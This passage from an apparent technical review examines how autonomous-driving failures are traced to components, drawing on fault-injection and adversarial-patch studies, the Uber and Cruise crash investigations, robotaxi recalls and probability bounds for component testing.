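Sun and colleagues changed the images slightly so that the networks missed the vehicle in one to four consecutive frames. Some tracks went badly off course, while others returned to the original path. Timing mattered, since on one track disturbing frames 5 and 6 did more damage than disturbing frames 11 and 12. In another case, disturbing frames 9 and 10 pulled the track further off course than disturbing frames 9, 10 and 11.

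The widening search may explain this odd result. After a gap, the filter can start tracking the wrong vehicle, depending on which vehicles are nearby when detections resume. Sun and colleagues conclude that the interaction between the networks and the filter creates uncertainty that tests of the networks alone cannot reveal. Their examples support this, but they cover individual tracks and give no overall rates, so they do not show how often the filter corrects for the detector's errors.

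*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies stop signs carrying printed patterns that hide them from a detector. Earlier researchers had judged such patterns by the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed the signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4 and measured the miss rate in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers, and deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates.

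The most effective pattern hid the sign in 71% of frames, but no pattern made the car cross the stop line at speeds where the car stopped reliably for an ordinary sign. Most misses came at long range, where they did not matter. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one pattern that hid the sign in 53% of frames overall hid it in fewer than 10% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The tracker also keeps an object for several frames after the detector loses it, so scattered misses are harmless.

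Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patterns, partly by generating them with the mix of apparent sign sizes that an approaching car sees. For the 71% pattern, this raised the overall miss rate only to 74%, but raised the rate at the distances that matter from 33% to 55%. At 25 mph, the car now crossed the line in nine runs out of ten. An experiment that injected misses at the average rate, regardless of distance, would have shown almost no difference between the two patterns.

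Whether the original patterns were harmless also depended on the rest of the car. At 35 mph, one of them caused no violations when the car could brake hard. With gentler braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The risk was much greater for pedestrians than at stop lines. An existing patterned T-shirt, used without redesign, led to collisions in 47% of runs on average. The stop-sign result is therefore not evidence that driving systems generally tolerate missed objects.

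### Independent misses and long runs of misses

In the stop-sign simulations, each frame's chance of a miss was independent of the frame before. Real misses often come in runs, because the same glare or unusual posture lasts for many frames. Runs matter because a tracker with Apollo's settings drops an object only after six consecutive frames without a detection.

Consider a detector that misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that six given frames are all misses is

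0.2⁶ = 0.000064

Now suppose that the overall rate is still 20% but that, after one miss, the next frame is also a miss 90% of the time. The chance becomes

0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.12

which is about 1,800 times as high. Both detectors would get the same score on a set of unrelated images. Injecting independent misses can therefore make a dangerous detector look safe, and testers would do better to replay sequences of errors recorded from the real detector.

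### DriveFI's search for dangerous moments

Errors injected at random times rarely cause a crash, because a car can tolerate an error at most moments of a drive. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) built a tool called DriveFI to find the moments when an error would be dangerous. They tested the driving systems NVIDIA's DriveAV and Apollo 3.0 in six simulated scenarios. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

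About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. In 2,400 of them, the injection flipped bits in the graphics processor. Of those runs, 1.9% changed a driving command without endangering the car. The software recalculates its outputs several times a second, so a correct value soon replaces a wrong one. Another 7% or so made the software crash or hang. Jha and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a backup system would handle those failures.

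For the targeted search they defined 41 types of fault, such as setting the throttle to its maximum or removing an obstacle. Each could strike at any of the 2,400 frames in an Apollo scenario, which gives 98,400 candidate faults. At nine minutes a run, simulating them all would take 615 days. DriveFI replaces most of these runs with a calculation:

1. It records a normal run without faults.
2. For each candidate fault, a Bayesian network estimates the car's speed, position and heading one time step later. Jha and colleagues trained this network on runs with and without faults.
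3. DriveFI calculates δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop.
4. It keeps the fault if δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it.
5. The testers simulate the faults that remain.

DriveFI selected 561 faults from three Apollo scenarios in under four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 (82%) caused hazards, nearly all of them accidents involving a pedestrian. These faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake.

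The comparison with random injection somewhat overstates DriveFI's advantage. The three scenarios had 295,200 candidate faults, of which at least 460 were hazardous, so 5,000 random draws would have found about eight hazards on average. The actual random campaign probably found none partly because it used other kinds of fault, including the bit flips. Even so, eight hazards in a month of simulation would be far fewer than 460 in two and a half days. DriveFI is a good way to find dangerous cases, but it does not estimate how often faults lead to crashes, because it deliberately looks for the worst moments.

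Jha and colleagues also corrupted outputs for 10 to 100 consecutive frames. Some of these longer faults caused hazards, although single faults of the same types, injected at random moments, had not. In one DriveAV run, the car received false throttle values for 30 frames, about four seconds, and compensated by braking. In an Apollo run, the car received 30 such frames so late that it could not stop in time.

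They ranked Apollo's outputs in two ways and got very different results. The first ranking used the share of injected runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the middle of its lane, than in any normal run. Steering ranked highest at 46%, followed by lane classification at 43%, obstacle classification at 10% and throttle at 7%. The second ranking used each output's share of the 561 critical faults. Throttle ranked highest at 24%, while lane type accounted for about 2% and steering for about 1%. False steering values easily disturb the car's path, but sudden acceleration when a pedestrian is ahead is more likely to kill someone.

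The ranking also differed between driving systems. False lane and obstacle outputs did much less harm in DriveAV, which has a separate network that detects free road space.

### Two or three perception models in parallel

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) tested running several perception models side by side as a defence against errors in any one of them. They used the driving simulator CARLA and three sizes of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. They corrupted a model by changing random weights in one of its layers, and the damage lasted for the whole run. With two or three models running, a voter accepted a detection only if two models gave the same label and closely overlapping boxes. Otherwise, it produced no output and the car kept its current speed and course.

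| Models running | Working | Corrupted | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Two | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Two | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Three | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 2 | 5 or 7 |
| Three | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Where two numbers appear, Wen and colleagues tried two different sets of models. With three models, one of them corrupted, the car had no collisions in either set. With two models, one of them corrupted, it did badly because the voter could detect a disagreement but not identify which model was right. The car then drove on without an update and hit the vehicle in front. Braking whenever the models disagreed would probably have led to fewer of these collisions and more needless stops, so the result depends partly on the voter's rule.

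The experiment is also small. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and every run used the same short route. More seriously, the testers damaged each model separately. All three models came from the same family and received the same camera images, so in real use glare or an unfamiliar vehicle could well cause errors in all three at once. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) varies the input instead, giving one detector images from up to five cameras in different positions. That should help with glare on a single lens, but the tests use stored images, so they cannot show the effect on collisions.

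### Tracing simulated crashes to a component

Testers can also start from a crash and work back to the component that caused it. This is hard in a closed loop because each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, as Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for the component that caused a crash by replacing components' outputs with perfect ones. The simulator supplies correct detections, predictions and positions, and it can move the car exactly along the planned path to imitate perfect control. It cannot supply a perfect planner, because no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best path in the time available. The tool therefore first reruns the scenario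 with everything except the planner made perfect. If the crash still happens, the tool attributes it to the planner. Otherwise it makes the other components perfect one at a time until the crash disappears, and then narrows the cause down to a single output message.

The tool identified the right component every time on a set of real bugs, but real crashes often have less clear causes. If correcting either perception or prediction would have prevented the crash, the tool attributes it to perception because it tries correcting perception first. If no planner could have avoided the crash, the tool still attributes it to the planner.

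In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used both injection and substitution on Pylot, an open-source driving system. They began with 100 normal runs and added noise to one module at a time. Shifting the predicted paths of other vehicles by up to 1 metre caused failures in 45% of runs. Shifting the car's own planned path by up to 0.5 metres caused failures in 31%, and distorting the detected boxes by up to 50% caused failures in 19%. Which module seems to matter most depends on how much noise each receives. With noise of 0.5 metres in both modules, prediction caused failures in only 17% of runs, compared with 31% for planning. There is also no obvious way to equate metres of path error with a 50% error in a box. A fair comparison would inject errors of the size and frequency that each module actually produces.

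Wang, Cheng and colleagues then searched for scenarios in which the car crashed and only one module had erred in the half second before the crash. They judged each module against the inputs it received, so they did not count it as a planner error when the planner acted on a wrong detection. The table shows how many such crashes three search tools found, averaged over three repeats. AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor are older tools that search for any crash, while MoDitector searches for crashes caused by a chosen module.

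| Search | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer, all scenarios | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 |
| BehAVExplor, all scenarios | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 |
| MoDitector, joining a highway | 23.0 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 6.0 |
| MoDitector, leaving a highway | 7.7 | 24.3 | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| MoDitector, turning left | 14.0 | 13.3 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| MoDitector, turning right | 10.7 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

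Perception, prediction and planning each rank first in at least one row. The order for BehAVExplor reversed in a later experiment on the same driving system, with about 34 planning crashes and 19 prediction crashes. The counts also depend on where each tool searched, so they do not show how often each kind of crash would happen on the road.

The table leaves out crashes that could not be attributed to a single module, usually because several had erred. These made up 48% of the crashes that AVFuzzer found and 72% of those that BehAVExplor found. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Apollo. In its tests, 11 of 1,200 simulated drives ended in a collision, a needless stop or a wrong destination, and some of the collisions came from poor perception combined with faulty program logic. A ranking based only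 on single-module crashes would omit all such cases.

To check their attributions, Wang, Cheng and colleagues reran the crashes they had attributed to a single module, with that module's output corrected. This prevented 89% of the perception crashes, 89% of the prediction crashes and all of the planning and control crashes. The planning and control results are weaker evidence, because the "correct" output for those modules was to brake immediately, which would prevent many crashes whichever module was at fault.

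*AETHER* (2026), a more recent test of four planners, attributes 64% of at-fault collisions to the planner. This agrees with the high planning counts in some rows of the table, but the testbed was built to compare planners, so its result is weak evidence for ranking planning against perception. The 2025 and 2026 results therefore do not support a general ranking of the three modules.

Control comes last in every row of the table, yet the throttle and the controller's input topped DriveFI's list of critical faults. The results are compatible because they measure different things. Pylot's simple controller rarely makes a mistake by itself, but when testers force an error at that stage, little can correct it before it reaches the wheels. A team choosing components to study should know both how often each one errs and how much harm its errors do.

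### Simulated traffic and small counts

The simulator itself can cause crashes. A common method is log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat movements recorded on a real road, whatever the test car does. *AETHER* compares log replay with traffic that reacts to the test car. Under log replay, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed vehicle drove into a test car that had slowed down or left its recorded path. With reactive traffic, collisions that were not the test car's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 matched episodes. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but this difference could be due to chance.

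Anyone who counted every collision under log replay would have blamed the driving software for many crashes that the simulator caused. The four planners still ranked in the same order under both methods, so a simulator that misleads about why designs crash can still be good enough for comparing them. Nobody has yet tested whether AETHER's reactive traffic behaves like real drivers. Using a coarser road surface or leaving out the suspension model changed collision outcomes no more than repeating the same run did, so these simplifications seem harmless.

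Crashes can also be too rare to show which component is safer. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests several perception systems in a simulated car with the same braking software, running each on three random variations of 155 routes. Collisions that braking could have prevented occurred in 2 of 465 runs with the best system and 8 with the worst. Even if those two were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The systems differed more clearly in more frequent events, such as needless hard braking, but these are only indirect evidence about crashes.

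All these methods require testers to rerun a scenario, which is rarely possible after a failure on a real road. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a tool for heavy-vehicle software that ranks possible causes using only the incident recording. It also cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robotic systems, where failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed only one file. The repair record alone would therefore understate how many components were involved in a failure.

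## Accident investigations, recalls and fleet records

Real accidents include errors that no tester thought to inject, and a good investigation follows them through the system second by second. When choosing components to study, it helps to know which ones contributed to an accident, whether testing them alone would have exposed the problem, and whether a careful analyst would have picked them beforehand.

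### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators recovered what the software had made of the woman as the car approached:

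| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
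| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected her about 350 feet away, which left ample room to stop. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and whenever the label changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

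Testing the detector alone would have revealed the wrong labels if the test images included people pushing bicycles at night. The detector would have passed a test that scored only whether it detected an obstacle. The predictor might also have passed, because it could use a pedestrian's observed speed to forecast that she would cross outside a crosswalk, as long as her label stayed the same. A test that supplied correct, steady labels would therefore have missed the problem, which appeared only when the detector's labels changed and the predictor discarded its earlier observations at each change.

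An analyst had good reason to choose both parts. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and someone reading the design could have found that it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to people outside crosswalks.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second because false alarms could cause violent, needless manoeuvres. During that second the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, although the car gave her no alert. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not do so, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

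A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Braking at once with the faster build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. None of these settings came from training, so a study restricted to learned components would have missed them. These settings still depended on a learned component, because Uber added the delay to cope with false alarms.

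The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory brake avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at around 43 mph, the top speed at which the brake was designed to handle pedestrians.

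The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The previous autumn, Uber had stopped putting a second person in the car.

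In a fault tree, most of these failures would be inputs to an AND gate, because correcting any one of several might have saved the woman. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, and the car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. By then Uber had changed both how the software kept an object's history and how it predicted what pedestrians would do, so the rerun does not show which correction mattered most.

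### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and included a redacted copy of Exponent's report in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) interprets the same evidence more critically in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

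The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. While she was crossing its lane, it sped up by 8 mph because its learned predictor correctly forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. About two seconds before the other car hit her, the taxi's predicted paths for that car and the woman were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way. The predictor would have scored well on both forecasts in an offline test, yet no other component used them to anticipate a crash in the next lane.

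Whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact is disputed. The woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculates that braking had to begin by that moment to prevent contact. The taxi sent its first braking command about half a second later. Koopman argues that it had enough time to stop, but that is true only if it needed no time to recognise her.

The earlier warning, the other car's collision with her, is a better argument. It came 2.9 seconds before the taxi struck her, when the taxi was roughly 75 feet away and needed less than a third of that distance to stop. But Exponent writes that the taxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, unless the reaction had been slow or mild.

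What happened after the impact is clearer:

1. The taxi's tracking of the woman had become intermittent after the first collision. Just before contact, its own bodywork hid all but her raised leg from the lidar sensors used to locate impacts.
2. The collision detector relied on that poor track, placed her beside the taxi, and reported a side impact.
3. A side impact called for a less drastic response than a frontal one. Instead of making an emergency stop, the taxi was to stop in the outermost lane.
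4. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software looked for somewhere further on.
5. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only after the software detected that a wheel was slipping.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so this was another case in which the parts broadly worked as their designers intended. Exponent also found that losing the "pedestrian" label played no part in the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. The system's estimate of the woman's position mattered at this stage, even though the classifier would have been an obvious component to study.

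The collision detector would probably have passed a test that used accurate tracks. To expose the fault, testers would have needed the kind of track the system produces when a person is against the bumper. Such moments are so rare in ordinary driving data that they would barely affect a tracker's average score.

I doubt many analysts would have picked this component beforehand. A collision detector does almost nothing in normal driving, and Cruise had driven more than five million miles before one of its cars injured a pedestrian. A failure worksheet with the entry "reports the wrong side" could have led the team to the pull-over, but only if they had considered what the car should do after a crash.

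Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. According to a document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise told the agency that a taxi with the updated software would have stayed still after running the person over. That change addresses the dragging, but not the collision that preceded it.

### What operators have recalled since 2024

Recalls of driverless cars usually involve new software, but their official labels are nearly useless for identifying which component failed. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a compilation of federal data, lists six Waymo recalls from 2024 to August 2026, all under "Electrical System". The filings themselves often list the entire driving system as the component, so readers have to infer the faulty function from the description of what the cars did.

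The clearest prediction fault occurred in a driverless taxi run by Zoox, which Amazon owns. In April 2025, a car in Las Vegas slowly approached the path of an empty Zoox taxi from the side. The taxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the taxi slowed and steered right, but the car stopped and the two collided (Carrier Management, 2025). No one was hurt, and Zoox recalled 270 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph. A predictor can have a low average error and still be overconfident in one kind of encounter. Offline tests could have found the overconfidence by comparing the predicted probabilities with what drivers did when they crept up to a junction.

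A month later Zoox recalled software for a hazard similar to the one in San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stopped or barely moving taxi could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox said that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that would help only if a collision had put the person there. After the Cruise crash, any analyst of a driverless taxi had good reason to test how well it tracks people right beside it.

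Planning faults are more common in these filings than the attention given to perception might suggest. In December 2025 Zoox recalled software because its taxis crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The description concerns the paths the taxis planned and does not mention a failure to detect the lane lines.

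Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 involved both perception and planning. It covered 3,871 driving systems because cars could enter closed construction zones and keep driving, according to a letter from NHTSA. Askhoma's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones* quotes Waymo's filing, which attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other" hazards, and adds that some cars did not recognise the closed zones at all. Tests of perception alone could have revealed the missed zones, but not a planner that gave too little weight to a closure the car had detected.

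The fault persisted, and Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports two more recalls in November. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, they cover 4,488 vehicles, and the second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and reports that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways because it has no final fix.

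Waymo's cars had similar trouble with school buses. They would stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went out, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Since the cars had stopped or begun to stop, the fault was probably in deciding when to leave. Waymo updated the software, but Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that cars continued to pass stopped buses. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully deployed.

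This shows that the update left some of the problem in place. The update may still have helped, because the period after it was long and the number of cars may have changed. A recall is rather like the substitution experiments in a simulator. If a company corrects the supposed cause and the hazard continues, either the correction was poor or something else was also responsible.

Some recalls concern conditions that an analyst would surely have listed. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, and the company made operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. In June a Zoox taxi drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it, then braked hard, according to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*. Offline tests with images of floodwater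 and smoke would have been useful in both cases.

The false alarms that worried Uber can also cause crashes. In April 2024, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Zoox test car that had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, according to a chronology in an NHTSA document. A study that scored only missed objects would not have covered this hazard.

### Counting the causes of disengagements

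A disengagement occurs when a test car's software gives up control or its operator takes over. California has required companies to report these events, which are much more frequent than crashes and so offer more data. The best-known early analysis, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018), covers 144 cars that drove 1,116,605 miles between 2014 and 2017, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. It attributes 64% of the disengagements to machine-learned perception and decision-making.

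This history supports choosing learned components for closer study. It does not show that they caused 64% of the danger, because operators take over for many reasons, including caution, and the researchers had to infer causes from the companies' own brief descriptions. The raw data can also be very coarse. For example, after taking over, an Uber operator had ten seconds to press one of two icons on a tablet, "Critical" for a possible hazard or "Autonomy" for odd behaviour by the software.

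The share of incidents linked to a component also differs from the danger of an error in it. For an error E and a hazard H,

P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E)

Accident records help to estimate P(E | H), how often the error is present when something goes wrong, but they rarely show P(E), how often it is present overall. Suppose that changing object labels are present in 50% of hazardous drives and 40% of all drives, while a steering error is present in 5% of hazardous drives and 0.01% of all drives. Label changes would appear in the accident record ten times as often as the steering error, but a hazard is only 1.25 times as likely in a drive with label changes as in the average drive, and 500 times as likely in a drive with the steering error.

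Newer public records on driverless taxis consist mainly of crash reports and recalls, because the cars have no driver whose takeovers could be recorded. Crashes and recalls are far rarer than takeovers, but their descriptions are often detailed enough to distinguish a wrong forecast from a bad choice of path. These records are more useful for finding test scenarios than for calculating each component's share of the risk.

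Uber's record shows that a count of past incidents can badly mislead. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in self-driving mode, across all the company's test sites, between September 2016 and that crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. An engineer working from that list would probably have looked into needless braking, and might have welcomed the one-second delay.

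### Who assigns the cause, and what goes unrecorded

Companies usually decide what caused their own failures. The NTSB worked independently and had Uber's data, but that is rare. Exponent relied on information from Cruise, could not guarantee that it was complete, and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm that wrote the main report in Cruise's filing had both Cruise and GM as clients. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. The technical findings may still be right, and some of them embarrass Cruise, but outsiders cannot rerun the software to check them.

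Near misses are even less well documented. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, but at least road workers saw those incidents or a company's logs recorded them. If a car passes a foot from a pedestrian who never notices, the public will probably not hear of it, even though the perception error may be the same as one that kills someone.

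Hindsight also draws attention to the last error before the harm. In Tempe, the operator was looking at her phone, and in San Francisco, the collision detector reported the impact on the wrong side of the taxi. Both errors mattered, but a better collision detector would not have made the taxi slow down after it detected a woman being hit in the next lane, and an attentive operator would not have stopped Uber's predictor from discarding an object's tracking history when the object was reclassified. To avoid this bias, investigators can work backwards through the log and check whether a different output at each earlier step would have changed the outcome.

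An accident may involve no component error. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Even if the car detected the child as soon as the child was visible and braked at once, it might have been going too fast for a street full of children. Investigators need a standard for careful driving to judge that, and a component's test score does not provide one.

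Software updates make old accident records less useful as evidence, as they do old mileage, because the component that failed may no longer exist. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows that Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems in May 2025 for software older than a November 2024 release. The circumstances of a failure remain useful because testers can recreate them for any later design, for example a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road or lying against a bumper.

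## Probability calculations from component tests to a system failure rate

Accident records can show that an error in one component led to a death, but they rarely show how often that error occurs. Component tests can measure its frequency. Engineers then need a rule for combining the test results into a failure probability for the whole system. The rule they choose affects how many tests each component needs and whether they can leave any component untested.

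### Three components in a chain

Consider a system that fails on an encounter if any of its three components fails. Let the components fail independently, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. The system's failure probability Q then satisfies

1 − Q = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

Engineers test each component alone on n encounters. The chance that all three get through without a failure is

(1 − q₁)ⁿ(1 − q₂)ⁿ(1 − q₃)ⁿ = (1 − Q)ⁿ

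The complete system would have the same chance of completing n encounters without failure, so the 3/p rule for rare events still applies. Showing with 95% confidence that Q is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests of each component, the same number as for the complete system. Testing components separately is still useful because a team can do it before the rest of the system exists.

An engineer might instead set a separate limit for each component and add the limits up. For a total of 0.001, each component's limit has to be 0.001/3. The chances of a wrong conclusion also add up, so each limit can have only a third of the permitted 5%. The number of failure-free tests per component becomes

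n ≥ ln(3/0.05) / (0.001/3) = 3,000 × ln 60 ≈ 12,300

Separate limits for the three components take four times as many tests to support the same claim about the whole system. The extra tests guard against all three components being as bad as their own results allow, but such a system would be very unlikely to pass all three sets of tests. Separate limits are worth the extra tests only if someone needs them, such as a supplier who sells one component to several car makers.

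The components do not have to fail independently for the cheaper method to work. However their failures overlap, Q cannot exceed q₁ + q₂ + q₃, and the chance of n clean tests of each component is at most e^(−nQ). From reasoning of this kind, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a general limit:

Q ≤ min( ln(1/α) / N_min , 1 )

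Here α is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion, 0.05 for 95% confidence. In a chain, N_min is the number of tests of the least-tested component. If two components pass 3,000 tests each and the third passes 300, the upper limit on the system's failure rate is 0.01, ten times higher than if all three had passed 3,000.

With no tests of the third component, N_min is zero and the limit is 1. Every system meets that limit, so the bound is uninformative. The third component could fail every time even if the other two passed every test, and more tests of those two would not change this. Engineers may have other grounds for trusting the third component, such as a proof or a long record of use in similar conditions. The claim about the whole system then depends on how good those grounds are.

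### Backups and components that need no tests

Backups change the count. A minimal cut set is a group of components whose joint failure causes the system to fail, with no member to spare. In the invented car, the predictor forms one such set by itself, and the camera and lidar detectors form another together. N_min is now the smallest total number of tests in any minimal cut set. Bishop and Povyakalo work through this arrangement with 3,000 failure-free tests to share out:

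| Tests of predictor | Tests of camera | Tests of lidar | N_min | Limit on system failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 1,500 | 0.002 |

The best plan gives the predictor half the tests because it has no backup. The tests of the two detectors add up because each detector fails at least as often as both fail together. If they fail together with probability p, the chance that both pass 750 tests each is at most (1 − p)^1500. This holds even if fog blinds both at once, provided fog is as common in the tests as on the road.

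The drawback is that the method gives little credit for having a backup, because it never multiplies the miss rates of the two detectors. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start instead from how confident an assessor is that joint failures are no more common than independence would imply. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of this for the invented car's detectors, which miss 1% and 2% of pedestrians. The joint miss rate is then at most 0.0002 with probability 0.9, and otherwise could be as high as 0.01. Its expected value is at most

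0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0012

Most of that figure comes from the 10% doubt about whether the detectors fail together, so better evidence that they don't would reduce the figure more than better scores for either detector.

Sometimes the best plan leaves a component out entirely. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, use linear programming to find the best way to share out tests. One of their examples has five components and these minimal cut sets:

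{1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {5}

With 20,000 tests available, the best plan assigns 4,000 each to components 1, 2 and 3, 8,000 to component 5, and none to component 4. Every cut set then has 8,000 tests, which puts an upper bound of about 0.0004 on the system's failure probability. Component 4 can contribute to a system failure only if components 1 and 3 also fail, and the tests of those two already cover that case. A team can use the same reasoning to justify leaving a component out of a study, but only if it has identified the cut sets correctly. If component 4 could cause a system failure by itself in a way the analysts missed, these tests would not bound the system's failure probability.

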